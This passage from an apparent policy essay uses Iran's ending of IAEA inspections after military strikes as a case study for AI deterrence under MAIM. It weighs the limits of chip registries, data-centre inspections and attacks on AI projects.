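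Iran and its critics disagree about who is to blame for that loss. Najafi (2026), Iran's ambassador, argued in *Iran Statement at the IAEA BoG on Iran Safeguards Agreement* that the war had made safe access impossible and that the agency had withdrawn its own inspectors first. According to The Jerusalem Post, Grossi has dismissed the safety argument because inspectors continued to work in Ukraine throughout the war there. Both sides have a point, since the attacks interrupted the inspections but Iran has since chosen to keep inspectors away from undamaged sites too.

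Iran has also accused the IAEA of aiding its attackers, Israel and the United States, through inspections, a charge that Grossi "vigorously" rejected, as The National (2025) reported. More recently it objected to an American offer of $20 million for information about its nuclear work, which it said could tempt inspectors to spy. Iran has not produced public evidence that the agency passed on targeting information. But it has reasons for suspicion even without a leak, because safeguards require a state to declare where its plants are, and both rounds of attacks came within a day of an IAEA finding or report. Coe and Vaynman's argument that states resist monitoring because of what it exposes fits this case well.

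### What Iran says about deterrence

Part of MAIM's prediction came true in Iran, when two states used force to stop a rival they thought was getting too close to a decisive weapon. But the threat of force, which Iran had faced since its Natanz plant was exposed in 2002, had not kept it from accumulating enough material for about ten weapons.

The attacks did not produce transparency either. Hendrycks and colleagues expect the threat of sabotage to push states towards inspections, but Iran ended most of them. Pressure had not brought inspectors back in the 17 months after the first attacks, though it still might, since Iran has offered to accept verification again as part of a wider agreement.

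Iran's case also shows how hard it is to reassure a state that it will be safe if it stops. Grossi said Iran had not been rebuilding its bombed plants, yet the United States and Israel attacked again during negotiations. Iranian leaders could reasonably conclude that holding back had not protected them. The attackers could reply that Iran had blocked the inspections that would have proved it was holding back. Grossi has warned that the war may convince some in Iran's government that they need a bomb.

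These events fit both Fuhrmann's finding that latency is dangerous when others doubt a state's restraint and Volpe's argument that a state can get too close to a bomb to reassure anyone. They don't show which explanation is right, because Iran was both very close and widely distrusted.

Iraq, by contrast, continued to admit inspectors to its declared sites after Israel bombed its Osirak reactor in June 1981, while it expanded a secret enrichment programme that they discovered only in 1991. Historians disagree about how much the bombing caused this expansion. Iraq's cooperation created false confidence, whereas inspectors at least know what they can no longer account for in Iran.

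### What carries over to AI

An attack on an AI project would probably have some of the same effects. It could destroy known buildings but not what researchers had learned, and it would give the target a strong reason to hide its next attempt. It could also end any inspections the two sides had agreed on.

The Iranian experience is a particular problem for chip registries and location checks. A list of every large data centre would help inspectors, but a military could also use it to choose targets. Under MAIM, states are expected to open their data centres to rivals while leaving them vulnerable to attack. By contrast, under an agreement signed in 1988, India and Pakistan exchange lists of their nuclear installations every January and promise not to attack them. A similar promise for declared data centres would make a registry easier to accept, but it would remove the threat on which MAIM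 depends.

Other features of the Iranian case have no equivalent in AI. Inspectors had verified 98% of Iran's highly enriched uranium before the first attack, so they know what to look for when they return. Nobody has a comparable record of model weights, and after an attack on a data centre nobody outside the project would know how many copies had survived. Iran also had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with, whereas the United States and China both have them. Each can also veto any Security Council action against itself, so a referral like the one in September would achieve even less.

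Most AI-enabled weapons programmes would have no suitable target for an attack. Nuclear programmes are an exception, because a state that used AI to design components would still need enrichment or reprocessing plants, which a rival could attack as Israel and the United States attacked Iran's. A small biological weapons team running a downloaded model on a few dozen chips would have no data centre worth bombing. Stopping it would depend on police, suppliers and informants finding the people involved.
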